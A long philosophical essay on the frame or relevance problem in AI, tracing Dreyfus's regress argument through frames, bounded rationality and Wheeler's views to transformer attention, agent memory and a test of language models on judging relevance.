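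Neither of them was entitled to conclude from this alone that the task is impossible for a computer. A system doesn't have to examine everything just because anything might matter. Goldenrod almost never decides a race, so a bettor who never thinks of it will seldom lose money as a result. To show that rules can't handle the task, Dreyfus needed an argument about how rules select what is relevant.

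### The regress

Wheeler quotes the argument at length from *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Dreyfus considers a program that has to recognize two dots in a picture as eyes. It can do so only if it has already recognized the context as a face. To recognize a face, it has to separate features that matter, such as shape and hair, from shadows and highlights. It can do that only in some broader context, such as a home, where faces are to be expected. And to recognize the home, it has to treat the situation as social rather than meteorological, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds. The argument has three premises:

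1. A system can recognize the relevant features of a situation only in a context.
2. A system can recognize a context only by its relevant features.
3. A computer can recognize features and contexts only by applying rules.

Dreyfus concluded that each rule for recognizing a context needs another rule for a broader context, so the programmer "is faced with a regress of contexts".

The premise about features is plausible for eyes. *What Computers Can't Do* supports it with the example of a melody, in which the notes get their value from the tune and the listener doesn't identify each one first. But the premise isn't true of every feature. A camera can measure the brightness of a dot without anyone first identifying the dot as an eye, and in Dreyfus's account of learning to drive, the novice relies on a speedometer reading that anyone can recognize. Leibniz had hoped to build all concepts out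 of simple elements like these, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain that he needed them to avoid a regress. So the regress could stop at brightness and speed if someone could write the rules that lead from there to faces and homes.

It also does not follow that each context needs a broader one. In a crossword, the across and down answers depend on each other, yet people solve it by pencilling in guesses and keeping those that fit together. A program could likewise guess that the dots are eyes and the outline is a face, then check how well the two guesses agree, without first identifying the home.

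But someone would have to write the rules for what fits with what. This is easy for crosswords, since two words either share a letter or don't. For everyday life, the programmer would need rules for faces in mirrors, faces on coins, a clock with two dots on it, and every new case that comes up. So the regress is better read as an argument that the list of rules has no end than as a proof that a program could never get started. This conclusion is weaker, and a believer in symbolic AI could still hope that a very long list would be enough.

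Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, rejected Dreyfus's arguments in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, available on the website The Daily Papert. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe there was none, and of declaring impossible some programs "a beginner could write". The complaint is fair to some of Dreyfus's early remarks about chess, but less fair to the regress argument, which at least gives a reason why writing more rules might not help. By the 1980s, researchers also had some experience of trying to write more rules.

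### Birthday parties and hammers

Minsky proposed to deal with relevance by organizing facts around typical situations, in structures he called "frames", which are unrelated to frame axioms. A frame for a birthday party would list the essential features of such parties and fill in the rest with default assumptions, such as a cake and presents from guests. Once a program has the right frame, it needs to consider only the facts in it. The psychologist Roger Schank proposed a similar structure, the script, for standard sequences of events.

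Dreyfus objected that a program with frames still isn't in any situation, and has to work out which frame applies. If it detects a cake, candles and a dozen people, for example, these would fit a birthday, a wedding anniversary or a cookery class. The program needs a way to tell which features are relevant to the choice, and if that is another frame, it needs a way to select that frame too. Dreyfus called the result a regress of "frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

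The crossword point applies here too, because a program could try several frames and keep the best match. This works if the programmer has supplied the right frame and said what counts as a good match. It doesn't help at a birthday party where one guest has just learned that her father has died. People there stop caring about the cake without needing a stored description of birthday parties with bereavements.

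AI researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s mostly avoided the difficulty by working in micro-worlds, settings such as a table of coloured blocks, where the programmer decides beforehand what can matter. They expected to extend the same techniques to common sense. The Cyc project later tried to supply common sense directly, by having people type it in. According to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, Cyc held more than a million facts after six years, and critics thought the results unimpressive for the resources spent. Dreyfus would have predicted this, since a machine can't use facts that it has no means of applying to a problem. But Cyc's record doesn't prove his argument, because a bigger or better organized collection might have done more.

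Adding functions to the facts leads to the same problem. Suppose the entry for a hammer contains "for hammering" alongside its weight and material. Dreyfus, following Heidegger, argued that a function or value attached to an object is only one more fact about it, so the program still has to determine when "for hammering" matters. It matters when someone is hanging a picture, but not when the hammer is holding down papers in a draught or a child is about to step on it. A carpenter can tell these cases apart without looking up the function.

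Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman, played a computer game in which penguins and the player kick deadly blocks of ice at one another. Instead of storing facts about particular blocks, it represented the functions blocks could have in the game, and treated any block with a given function the same way. Dreyfus admired this, and thought Agre had understood the ready-to-hand better than Dreyfus himself had. But when a block with a given function came close, a rule dictated the response, such as kicking it. Pengi learned nothing, and Agre had decided in advance everything that could matter in its world. Dreyfus made the same criticism of the insect-like robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT. They relied on sensors instead of an internal model, so they had no stored description that could become outdated, but they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He thought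 both researchers had avoided the relevance problem rather than solved it.

### Good enough is good enough

Some defenders of symbolic AI reply that Dreyfus and Fodor set the standard too high. People, such as novice chess players, often miss consequences that they had all the information to foresee. Herbert Simon argued that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they settle for options that are good enough because their time and memory are limited. A robot could likewise ignore most of what it knows, think for a fixed time and act. If it sometimes forgot the spoon, it would be making the kind of mistake people make too.

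This disposes of the extreme form of Hamlet's problem, which is how a robot could ever be certain that it has missed nothing. Neither a robot nor a person can be certain of that. But people usually consider roughly the right things, so their mistakes are not spread at random over everything they know. A robot with the same limits on time and memory might instead consider irrelevant details, such as the date and the colour of the teapot.

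Wheeler presses this point with a dilemma. The shortcuts that make up bounded rationality include forgetting some things and ignoring features that the available options share. If a system has to choose when to use a shortcut, it must first work out what matters in the situation, which the shortcut was supposed to make unnecessary. If it uses the same shortcut everywhere, it may drop relevant information. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, whom Wheeler cites, describe a similar problem with memory. A system can't judge whether an item is relevant until it has retrieved it, and retrieving items one by one to check them is hopeless.

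Wheeler is right about choosing shortcuts by rule, but he dismisses shortcuts that never vary too quickly. People can use a fixed shortcut's results to adjust it until it keeps mostly what matters, as happened with Dreyfus's own example, betting on horses. According to FlowingData's *Using statistical models to win almost a 1b in horse race gambling* (2018), the gambler Bill Benter's computer model of Hong Kong racing used only about 20 inputs. It left out nearly everything that could affect a horse, including what the horse had eaten for breakfast. The model didn't need to detect that a quarrel or an allergy was decisive in a particular race, because it could be wrong about many races and still make Benter a fortune over thousands.

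Benter, though, had to think of the inputs. He became convinced that temperature affected how horses ran, and travelled to a library in south-west England to copy years of Hong Kong weather records. Entering them into his computer made no difference to the results. So a human expert was wrong about what was relevant, and he found this out through a statistical test on past races. Dreyfus made human handicappers sound more reliable than this. But Benter could only test factors he had thought of, and he needed data from many similar races, which someone deciding whether to take a job abroad doesn't have for their own decision.

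Bounded rationality is a good answer to the demand for certainty, and it can also be a good answer to the relevance problem when the task is narrow and repetitive. But it doesn't explain what sets the boundary on what an agent considers when the task could be of any kind.

### Within a context and between contexts

Wheeler divides the relevance problem in two. The intra-context frame problem is how a system can act appropriately within a context. The inter-context frame problem is how it can cope when the context changes, in a world where nobody can say how many contexts there are. A kitchen robot faces the first when it decides whether to move the spoon before pouring the tea, and the second when the smoke alarm goes off.

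Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms can solve the problem within a context, and his example is a robot that Barbara Webb built to model the female cricket. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song. The eardrum nearer to the song vibrates more strongly, so she can reach him by continually turning to that side. The nerve cells between her ears and her legs respond properly only to the rhythm of her own species' song, so sounds with other rhythms don't move her. As Wheeler puts it, the mechanism brings its context along with it, so she doesn't need to hear all the sounds in the field and then select the relevant one.

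The cricket has no evident need for representations, but Wheeler, unlike Dreyfus, doesn't reject them altogether. He describes another robot, designed by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues, that moves toward a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual system detects only relative motion, so it is blind when it stands still. As it moves, it builds a temporary map of nearby obstacles, combines this with the direction of the light, and picks the heading closest to the light that avoids a collision. Then it discards the map and starts again. The map records only which directions to avoid, relative to the robot, and no shapes or absolute positions. Wheeler calls such states action-oriented representations. They can be wrong, but the robot doesn't have to work out which of them are relevant, because it makes them for one purpose and uses them immediately.

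Wheeler admits that no collection of such mechanisms explains how a system copes with an open-ended range of new contexts. To explain this, he turns to systems in which many parts continually alter one another's behaviour, so that the whole can reorganize itself. Engineers have built small artificial networks of this kind, called GasNets, in which simulated chemicals spread through the network and change how its units respond. An evolutionary procedure produced GasNets that could control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Those tasks are much simpler than responding to a smoke alarm during tea, and Wheeler calls the evidence "far from decisive".

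Dreyfus disagreed, writing that "all representational states are part of the problem", including action-oriented ones. A system that can make many such representations still has to determine which ones a situation calls for, and adjust as the situation changes. He also thought that Wheeler had missed the familiarity with the world that lets people orient themselves, which is more basic than any particular task. On this view, people need no representations to respond to relevance, and Freeman's model of the brain shows how they could do without them.

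In his reply, Wheeler accepted that he had neglected this familiarity and agreed that its basis in the brain is probably non-representational. He still defended representations within a context. He argued that the special-purpose mechanism removes the problem there, whether or not it includes representations.

Wheeler's argument is stronger here, because the light-seeking robot is a counterexample to Dreyfus's general claim. It uses representations and has no difficulty determining which ones are relevant. Dreyfus could correctly reply that this is only because its designers gave it a single task, and that Brooks and Agre avoided the problem the same way. But that objection applies to any robot built for one task, including the cricket robot, which uses no representations. So these machines differ from people in the range of contexts they can handle, and neither Wheeler nor Dreyfus showed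 that leaving out representations would widen that range.

### Whether the problem arises for people

Dreyfus's boldest claim was that the relevance problem doesn't occur for human beings. The teacher who feels drawn to open a window doesn't search a store of neutral facts for the important ones. This is a reasonable claim about routine situations, because a person who holds no list of sentences about the room doesn't have to search one.

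Dreyfus recognized that the problem "reasserts itself" when the context changes. His answer drew on Merleau-Ponty, who described things at the edge of a person's attention as summoning her to look at them. A person facing the front of a house already feels some pull to go round and see the back. Dreyfus thought that other situations that have mattered in the past likewise remain on the horizon of what she is doing, ready to draw her attention. He suggested that this might correspond in the brain to the influence of attractors other than the current one. Freeman held that the rabbit's whole landscape of attractors collapses and forms again with each sniff, which would keep the animal from getting stuck in one.

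This explains how a parent at a party can hear her own child crying in another room, since crying has mattered before, but not how a bettor who has never heard of a jockey fighting with an owner can see at once what such a fight could do to the race. She has no past race of that kind on her horizon. Dreyfus had called this general form of the problem seemingly "intractable", and then declared that it was no longer a mystery once one sees that people experience relevance directly in the way their tasks summon them. This leaves unexplained how people can experience relevance directly, which was the original problem.

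In a version of the essay published in 2008, Dreyfus added that familiarity with how things behave allows people to "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". Shanahan objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Dreyfus doesn't explain how people figure this out, given that anything might be relevant. The objection is correct, and it weakens Dreyfus's argument more than Shanahan suggests. Stepping back to figure something out is deliberation, so if people handle the hardest cases this way, the relevance problem does arise for them, in the cases where it was supposed to be most troublesome for machines.

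Dreyfus might say that the bettor has seen quarrels elsewhere, at work or in her family, and that the news about the jockey strikes her as another one. This is probably right, and it means that she generalizes from one part of her life to another, which Fodor regarded as the clearest case of thinking that can draw on information from anywhere. A theory of how people do this would solve much of the relevance problem, and it need not be Heideggerian. For example, Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars have proposed that many specialized processes in the brain evaluate relevance in parallel, each for its own domain, and that a shared workspace combines their contributions.

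"The problem doesn't arise" could mean two things, depending on what the problem is. One problem is how to search a database of sentences for the relevant ones. This doesn't arise for people, assuming they have no such database, or for a thermostat. Another is how a physical system manages to respond to what matters in situations it has never met. This arises for anything that does so, including people, who sometimes fail, as when someone lifts the cup and sends the spoon to the floor. Dreyfus gave good reasons to think that people don't succeed by searching sentences. He sketched how they might succeed in familiar situations, but for unfamiliar ones he did little more than describe their success.

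### The premise about rules

People also recognize eyes by the face and the face by the eyes, so if this mutual dependence were enough to stop a machine, it would stop people too. Dreyfus exempted people because he thought they recognize contexts by skill. His case against computers therefore depends on the premise that a computer can recognize a context only by applying a rule.

The premise fairly described symbolic programs, in which a programmer had to write down what counts as a face or a party. It is not obviously true of computers in general. Every computer follows rules for manipulating numbers, but these need not be rules about things like faces or parties, which are the only rules Dreyfus's regress concerns. A network that has learned from examples to respond to a whole scene may contain no such rules.

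## How a language model settles what is relevant

A language model is a network of this kind. Nobody gives it rules for recognizing faces or birthday parties, but to continue a text sensibly, it has to use some of what came earlier and disregard the rest. Much of this selection happens in a step engineers call attention. Attention in this sense is a short calculation, not a mind concentrating on something, and it bears directly on Dreyfus's premise that a computer can recognize a context only by applying a rule.

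### From words to weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a long list of numbers set during training. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. The starting vector for "class" is the same in a story about a school as in one about railway carriages. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a stack of layers then refines each vector according to the tokens around it.

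One of their examples is the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". Suppose the model has got as far as "it". In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score an earlier token against "it", the model multiplies the query for "it" by that token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The scores then determine how much of each token's value goes into the vector for "it". The formula for the whole calculation is:

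Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains all the scores. Vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores, and dividing by √d corrects for this. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total.

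Suppose the keys have only four entries, and the scores for "class", "student" and "because" are 4, 1 and −2. We divide each score by the square root of the number of entries, which is 2, to get 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. If we ignore the other words, we can divide each of these by their sum, 9.41, to get weights of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The layer mixes the three values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "it", which now contains a good deal of information about the class.

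Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads that use different learned tables. One head may track what pronouns refer to while another tracks which noun a verb agrees with. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes that each layer also contains a second, simpler network, which may add relevant context to the vectors. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to give a probability to every possible next token.

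Attention scores every earlier token in the text at once, so the model doesn't need a separate search within that text. Softmax turns these scores into weights that are never exactly zero, so every earlier token can contribute a little. A symbolic program, by contrast, has to retrieve a sentence from memory before it can test whether it is relevant.

### How training sets the weights

Before training, the numbers in the tables are random, and "it" is as likely to draw on "because" as on "class". Engineers then run the model on text and code, often trillions of words, and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each number would affect the error, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the error.

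Suppose somebody in a story leaves a spoon in a teacup. A page later, a child snatches up the cup, something clatters to the floor, and the next sentence begins "She bent down to pick up the". A model that uses the earlier page will give "spoon" a higher probability than one that doesn't. Training corrects the model using only the actual next word of the story, and this adjusts the model towards using the earlier page. Nobody marks the earlier sentence as relevant or writes the rule that a cup's contents move with the cup, which Shanahan's robot needed.

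Developers then train the model on examples of good responses and adjust it to favour the kinds of response that human raters rank highly. For agents, they also use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as whether code passes its tests. If attempts that draw on a certain kind of line in an error message succeed more often, training makes such attempts more likely, even though nothing in the reward identifies which line mattered.

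The weight of 0.79 measures how much of the value for "class" goes into the mixture, which doesn't establish that the model treats "class" as the most relevant word. If that value consists of tiny numbers, even a large weight will add almost nothing. Later layers may also not use what an earlier one mixed in. And after the first layer, the vector for "class" already contains information from "student" and "chose", so a head that draws on "class" may be using information about the student.

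Millière and Buckner point out that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model relies on it. To show that, researchers have to change the model's internal states and see how its output changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states. The model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, a task that requires, for example, preferring "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though "cabinet" is the nearest noun. A simple test of the same kind for the story would be to delete the sentence about the spoon and check whether "spoon" becomes less probable.

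### The rule nobody wrote

Attention follows a rule, the formula above, but that formula is the same for a recipe and a racing report and contains nothing specific to either. Dreyfus's regress of contexts depends on a different kind of rule, one that uses a home to identify a face and a social situation to identify the home.

In a sentence that begins "After the ground ball and the double play, the closer", the word "ground" could mean earth, "ball" could mean a dance, "play" could mean a drama, and "closer" usually means nearer. The vector for "ball" draws on "ground", the vector for "play" draws on "double" and "ball", and the vector for "closer" draws on all of them. Over several layers, the vectors come to reflect the baseball senses of these words. The model doesn't have to establish that the text is about baseball before interpreting the words. Any pattern in the vectors that corresponded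 to baseball would be a product of the same calculation.

People solve crosswords this way too, but nobody has to write the model's rules for what fits with what, because training sets them as numbers. Attention is compatible with two of Dreyfus's premises, that features and context each depend on the other. It conflicts with his premise that a computer can recognize features and contexts only by applying rules about them.

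A defender of symbolic AI might reply that the numbers are simply rules in an unfamiliar notation. Dreyfus and Dreyfus answered this objection in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They granted that one can always describe a trained network as detecting features, by collecting the input patterns that activate each unit and inventing a name for each collection. But they argued that such features are not a theory of the subject, because teaching the network one more example could change what some of the units detect.

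They had some evidence for this. A network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships had a few units that roughly matched concepts such as generation and nationality, but most of its units matched nothing anyone could name. In the 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus also cited NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points and found no consistent set of higher-order features.

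Millière and Buckner describe work that traced subject–verb agreement to identifiable parts of a language model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that findings of this sort make it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate linguistic patterns. Such findings also weaken Dreyfus's formalization claim somewhat, since a researcher who could read a network's workings as intelligible rules would have written down part of what he thought nobody could. But linguists had good rules for verb agreement long before language models existed, and nobody has yet extracted rules from a network for what matters at a party where a guest has had bad news.

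### Why Dreyfus expected neural networks to struggle

Dreyfus and his brother saw early on that the argument against rules didn't apply to neural networks. They wrote in 1988 that the symbolic approach was failing because it wrongly assumed that there must be a theory of every domain, and that neural networks didn't depend on that assumption. They still suspected that neural networks "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail".

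One reason was how much data seemed to be needed to learn what is relevant. In a story from the 1992 introduction, a baseball manager consults a computer and sends in a substitute batter, who hits a home run. The team's owner is annoyed, because the computer showed that the substitute had the lower batting average. The manager replies that the substitute had the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner answers that he does badly against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. The computer can go on supplying such facts forever. To know which of them count, the manager has to see what sort of situation he is in, but to see that, he has to know which facts count. Dreyfus called this the circularity of relevance.

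He then considered a learning procedure that David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling designed to break the circle with statistics. It begins by treating no feature of a situation as relevant. It records how things turn out when each feature is present or absent, and starts using a feature once the record shows it makes a difference. Dreyfus thought "something vaguely of this sort" was probably what the brain does. But a feature may matter only in combination with others, or only in certain situations, and the number of records needed to cover all the cases grows exponentially. The procedure also could not add a feature that wasn't on its original list.

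Attention avoids much of this problem because it doesn't keep a separate record for each combination. The same learned tables produce a score for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The tokens' vectors already contain some information about the surrounding text, so the score for "left-handed" can differ between a text about pitchers and one about scissors. The features are also learned in training rather than listed by a programmer. Dreyfus was right that tallying every combination was hopeless, but he was wrong to expect no substantial progress in the foreseeable future. His reasons were ignorance about the brain and limits on computer memory, both practical obstacles, and he never claimed to have shown that a network couldn't in principle learn relevance.

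His other reason was that a network might learn the wrong thing from its examples. He told a story, without giving a source, about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, even on photographs it hadn't seen. But when the researchers took a new set of pictures, it failed. Eventually someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

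Engineers could prevent such mistakes by designing a network that could learn only the kinds of pattern they had in mind. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the common sense would then be the engineers', and wouldn't help the network in a context they hadn't foreseen. They concluded that to learn human-like associations from its own experience, a network "must share our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that can be injured.

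### Whether human text can take the place of a body

Their argument shows that a network has to respond to the similarities people respond to, but it doesn't quite show that the network must have a body with human needs. Having such a body is one way to acquire those responses. Whether a network can also acquire them from text written by people with such bodies is an open question.

Dreyfus's 2002 essay described three bodily influences on learning: the brain's built-in structure, the order in which people meet things, and the satisfactions they share. Training on text partly substitutes for the second and third. Like the order in which people meet things, text favours what is within reach, because people write more about cups and doors than about the dust on top of a wardrobe. A model has no satisfactions, but the people who rank its responses do, and their rankings change its parameters.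 Nothing in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, copies the brain's built-in structure.

A language model can learn much of the background, meaning what everyone takes for granted, from text that rarely states it. No novelist explains that a dropped spoon falls, but stories depend on such facts, and a model has to use that dependence to predict the next word well. A reader who had never seen a spoon could learn a good deal about spoons from a thousand stories in which people drop, lick and bend them. Text is poor at conveying what people can do but can't describe, such as how hard to squeeze a wet mug.

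The substitute is also imperfect where text is plentiful. Millière and Buckner report that a superficial change in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that it had sometimes learned the equivalent of shadows. People do this too, as when a student memorizes the form of an exam question, but they generally know that the colour of the paper doesn't matter. So text teaches a network many of the similarities that people recognize, along with some that they don't. Tests can measure how often the wrong ones spoil a model's judgment. But the condition that Dreyfus and Dreyfus laid down was too strong, because a network can acquire a large part of the human sense of what resembles what without having needs or a body.

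### Learning from records of skill

Dreyfus's case against computer chess had a similar gap. He ruled out the possible methods one by one, which works only if the list of methods is complete. Martin and Williams show that he left out machines that use records left by skilled people, as Deep Blue did with its store of grandmaster games.

Deep Blue weighed a stored move by taking into account how the game had ended, how often people had played the move, how strong those players were, and whether the published record of the game annotated it. If a move had led to victory often enough, Deep Blue could play it without searching ahead and save the time for later.

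The stored games also contain the exceptions that Dreyfus thought heuristics would miss, such as games in which a grandmaster gave up a queen for a pawn and won. Deep Blue could copy such a move even though nobody had explained it and perhaps nobody could.

Deep Blue did this by applying explicit rules to positions stored as symbols. So even a symbolic program can draw on skill that nobody has formalized, if its rules are about records of skilled play. Martin and Williams call the stored games the "crucial factor" in Deep Blue's victory. This is probably too strong, because the program still had to search once a game left familiar positions, but the point about Dreyfus's list doesn't depend on their claim.

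A language model takes the same option much further, because its records cover most of what people write about and it can do more than repeat them. This is the best case for saying that AI has sidestepped Dreyfus's argument. His formalization claim still stands, since nobody has written the background down as rules. But his competence claim also needed the premise that a machine could act as people do only by following explicit rules, and that premise fails.

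A language model's abilities come from the people who left the records, and one could object that the intelligence therefore still belongs to them. Dreyfus made this objection to networks that learn from labelled examples, where he thought the person who chooses the examples "is furnishing the intelligence". Martin and Williams offer a friendlier version, in which ChatGPT is one component of an "extended-mind cyborg", a partnership where people supply the training text and the prompts. But a chess student who learns from old games also gets her skill from other people, and we still say that she can play.

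The objection is stronger for situations the records don't cover. Dreyfus's example was the energy crisis of 1973, when the world changed so abruptly that even a network's human trainer might not have known the right responses. He saw reinforcement learning as a partial answer, because it relies on feedback from the world and doesn't need an expert. He cited a backgammon program that reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without anyone telling it which moves were correct.

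In backgammon the rules determine who has won, but in most human affairs, as Dreyfus noted, somebody has to decide what to reward. Developers have partly dealt with this by choosing tasks with checkable results and by asking people to rank responses. Ranking fits the pattern Martin and Williams describe, because the raters don't have to state what makes a response good. It also means that on questions without a checkable answer, the model learns from what raters happen to notice and approve of.

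### What reaches the model

Attention can weigh only what is in the model's input, called the context window. Windows are limited, partly because attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Semantic Decomposition and Selective Context Filtering* (2025) points out that most practical uses can easily exceed even the largest windows, so designers have to filter what goes in. This filtering has to select what is relevant before attention can begin.

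A bigger window would help, but it makes it harder for attention to pick out the relevant words. In the example above, "class" got a weight of 0.79 against two other words. Suppose the text also contained 999 more tokens with the same low score as "because". Each would get a tiny weight, but together they would take nearly all the weight, leaving about 0.02 for "class". To restore the weight of 0.79, the score for "class" would have to rise from 2.0 to about 7.2. This isn't a fixed limit, because training can produce gaps that large and a model has many heads. Still, *Context operations to architecture modelling output from large language models* (2026) reports that models tend to use material in the middle of a long input less than material near either end, and that the problem grows as the input fills more of the window.

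Agents deal with the limit by keeping most information outside the window and fetching it when they need it. Suppose the woman with the white mug told her kitchen robot in March that her brother made the mug. In June she asks the robot to put her brother's mug on the shelf. The robot searches its notes for "brother" and "mug", and the right note enters the window, where attention can connect it to her request. A typical search tool gives each note a vector and returns the notes whose vectors are closest to the query's.

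But searching by resemblance can return irrelevant notes and miss relevant ones. Dreyfus's bettor needs to know that goldenrod grows by the track, but a note about goldenrod doesn't resemble the question of which horse will win. An agent would find that note only if it searched for allergies, or for anything unusual about the course. It may well do so, since it has learned from text what sorts of things upset horses, and it can run a second search if the first turns up something odd. Horgan and Tienson's difficulty still remains, because the agent can't judge the relevance of a note it hasn't read.

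The agent also has to decide what to write down. When the woman mentioned her brother in March, nothing in the conversation showed that the remark would matter in June. If the agent recorded only the day's tasks, no later search will find the remark. People forget things too, but a person often remembers a remark when it becomes useful, without having categorized it correctly in advance.

The agent chooses its searches and notes with the same learned numbers that it uses for everything else, so it doesn't first need a rule for recognizing contexts, and the regress of contexts doesn't start again. But the practical side of the relevance problem does return, because the agent has to find the few things that matter in a store too large to go through. A learned sense of what is worth looking for reduces this problem, as it does for an experienced detective, but it can't guarantee that the agent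 will look in the right place.

### Fixed weights and the intentional arc

Dreyfus liked neural networks partly because they resembled Merleau-Ponty's intentional arc, in which past experience changes how the present looks. In the 2002 essay, he suggested that a sufficiently brain-like network's response would depend on both the input and the state left by earlier inputs. He compared that state to the expectations an expert brings to a situation.

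A language model does something similar within a single task. If an agent reads that a customer is deaf, that fact can affect how it handles every later message, including one containing only "call me". The earlier tokens influence the vectors for the later ones, so the agent doesn't have to stop and look the fact up.

The resemblance does not hold between tasks, because the numbers in a trained model ordinarily stay the same until its developers train it again. If the kitchen robot breaks a wet mug on Monday, the same model controls it on Tuesday, with at most an added note that wet mugs are slippery. Dreyfus described what a learner acquires as "not represented in the mind and added on to the present experience", and a note that a program pastes into the context window is very nearly what he was ruling out. Shakeri (2026) makes the same complaint in *The Metaphysics We Train*, writing that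 a system "has a library; it does not have a history" if it relies on external memory.

The contrast is fair, although a model does have a history in the sense that training changed it the way experience changes a person. Developers can also train the next version on what happened to the last. The developers then close the arc over weeks or months, whereas a waiter who drops a wet glass is more careful with the next one. For tasks that depend on facts, a note may work as well as a changed habit. A note is likely to work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, which are the ones Dreyfus cared about most.

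### Computing relevance without caring

Shakeri accepts that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering. But he objects that attention captures context by "mathematically *demanding* relevance through dot products rather than *caring* about it". To care, in Heidegger's sense, is to have one's own life at issue in what one does. Shakeri traces care to mortality, arguing that people's choices matter to them because their time is limited, while a model can run any number of times and has nothing to lose.

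Shakeri finds this lack of care in the softmax formula itself. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so each token counts only by comparison with the others, and he argues that this excludes any significance that resists comparison. He reads too much into the arithmetic. A weight of 0.79 sets how much of one vector to mix into another, not how much anything matters. A model that uses softmax in every layer can still generate text saying that no saving of money would justify letting a patient die.

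Shakeri himself says that much of his case concerns what kind of thing a model is. Read that way, his objection would hold even if a model picked out everything a caring person would. The objection would then have no bearing on the competence claim, though it might matter to whether a machine can have goals of its own.

But Shakeri also says a lack of care explains certain failures. He describes a medical triage program that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients, a policing program that keeps sending officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed, and a recommendation program that promotes outrage because it gets clicks. Each does what its designers specified. A manager who carries out a bad policy may at least feel uneasy about it, but Shakeri argues that none of these programs can recognize that its specification is wrong, because a system without care has no standpoint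 from which to question its objective.

These programs had no information that would have let them object. A triage program that receives only costs and diagnoses can't detect an injustice, whatever its goals. A language model given the same instruction in words can reply that the plan would deny care to the sickest patients, because it has learned from many texts in which people raise such objections. Shakeri also writes that an AI system "minimizes loss as its entire being", where loss is the measure of error in training. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a closely related inference, from how a system learned to a complete account of what it does. A model in use isn't minimizing its training loss, because the numbers set during training no longer change.

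*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), another Heideggerian account, treats hallucination, a model's production of fluent falsehoods, as the structural result of simulating relations in language without any grounding in existence. If that is right, some of these errors should persist even with better training. Shakeri disagrees and regards hallucination as a calibration error that engineers can fix with better data and checking. Both accounts draw on Heidegger and hold that models lack care, but their predictions about hallucination differ, which suggests that the lack of care alone doesn't predict much about how models behave.

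The objection bears on competence only if caring affects what an agent notices. Suppose an agent is arranging a delivery, and the customer's last email mentions in passing that her husband has gone into hospital. A considerate clerk would see at once that the delivery slot is no longer the main thing, and would offer to postpone the delivery. If agents kept missing such remarks in situations unlike anything in their training, and more text and feedback didn't help, that would be a reason to think caring contributes something that training can't. The case would be stronger if machines with something like needs of their own did better. If agents instead caught these remarks about as often as considerate people do, they wouldn't need to care in order to tell what was relevant, though caring might still matter a great deal to the customer.

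## What tests of AI agents show about judging relevance

Researchers can test whether agents notice things like the remark about the husband in hospital, but a badly designed test prompts the agent to look for them. If researchers show an agent the customer's email and ask whether anything in it affects the delivery, the agent only has to find the remark, whereas the clerk had to realize that there was something to look for.

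A fair test therefore leaves the agent to find the relevant facts itself among irrelevant ones. It also changes the situation partway through, since Wheeler's harder problem was how a system copes with moving from one context to another. Graders judge what the agent did or produced, not how well it explained itself, because a language model can explain sensibly what matters in a delivery and still book the van for a day when nobody is at home.

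### A route to the library

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) describes a test written with the philosophers' frame problem in mind. Each model played a city guide and received a list of ten facts, including an old café, a broken-down car, children playing in a square, flashing windows in a distant building, free ice cream at a shopping mall, a block of flats that might collapse at any moment, and mimosa in bloom. The model had to say which facts affected a visitor's route to the library and which it could ignore, and then suggest a route. In a follow-up question, the path near the café was closed and the visitor wanted to take a train to the museum afterwards.

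Oka tested twelve models, one of them in two versions, and gave each version five fresh attempts. ChatGPT 4o marked the answers out of 60, with ten points each for selecting relevant information, keeping track of the situation, logic, adaptability, route quality, and clarity.

| Model | Average score | Range over five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
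| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 28 each time |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi-3, compressed version | 19.0 | 19 each time |
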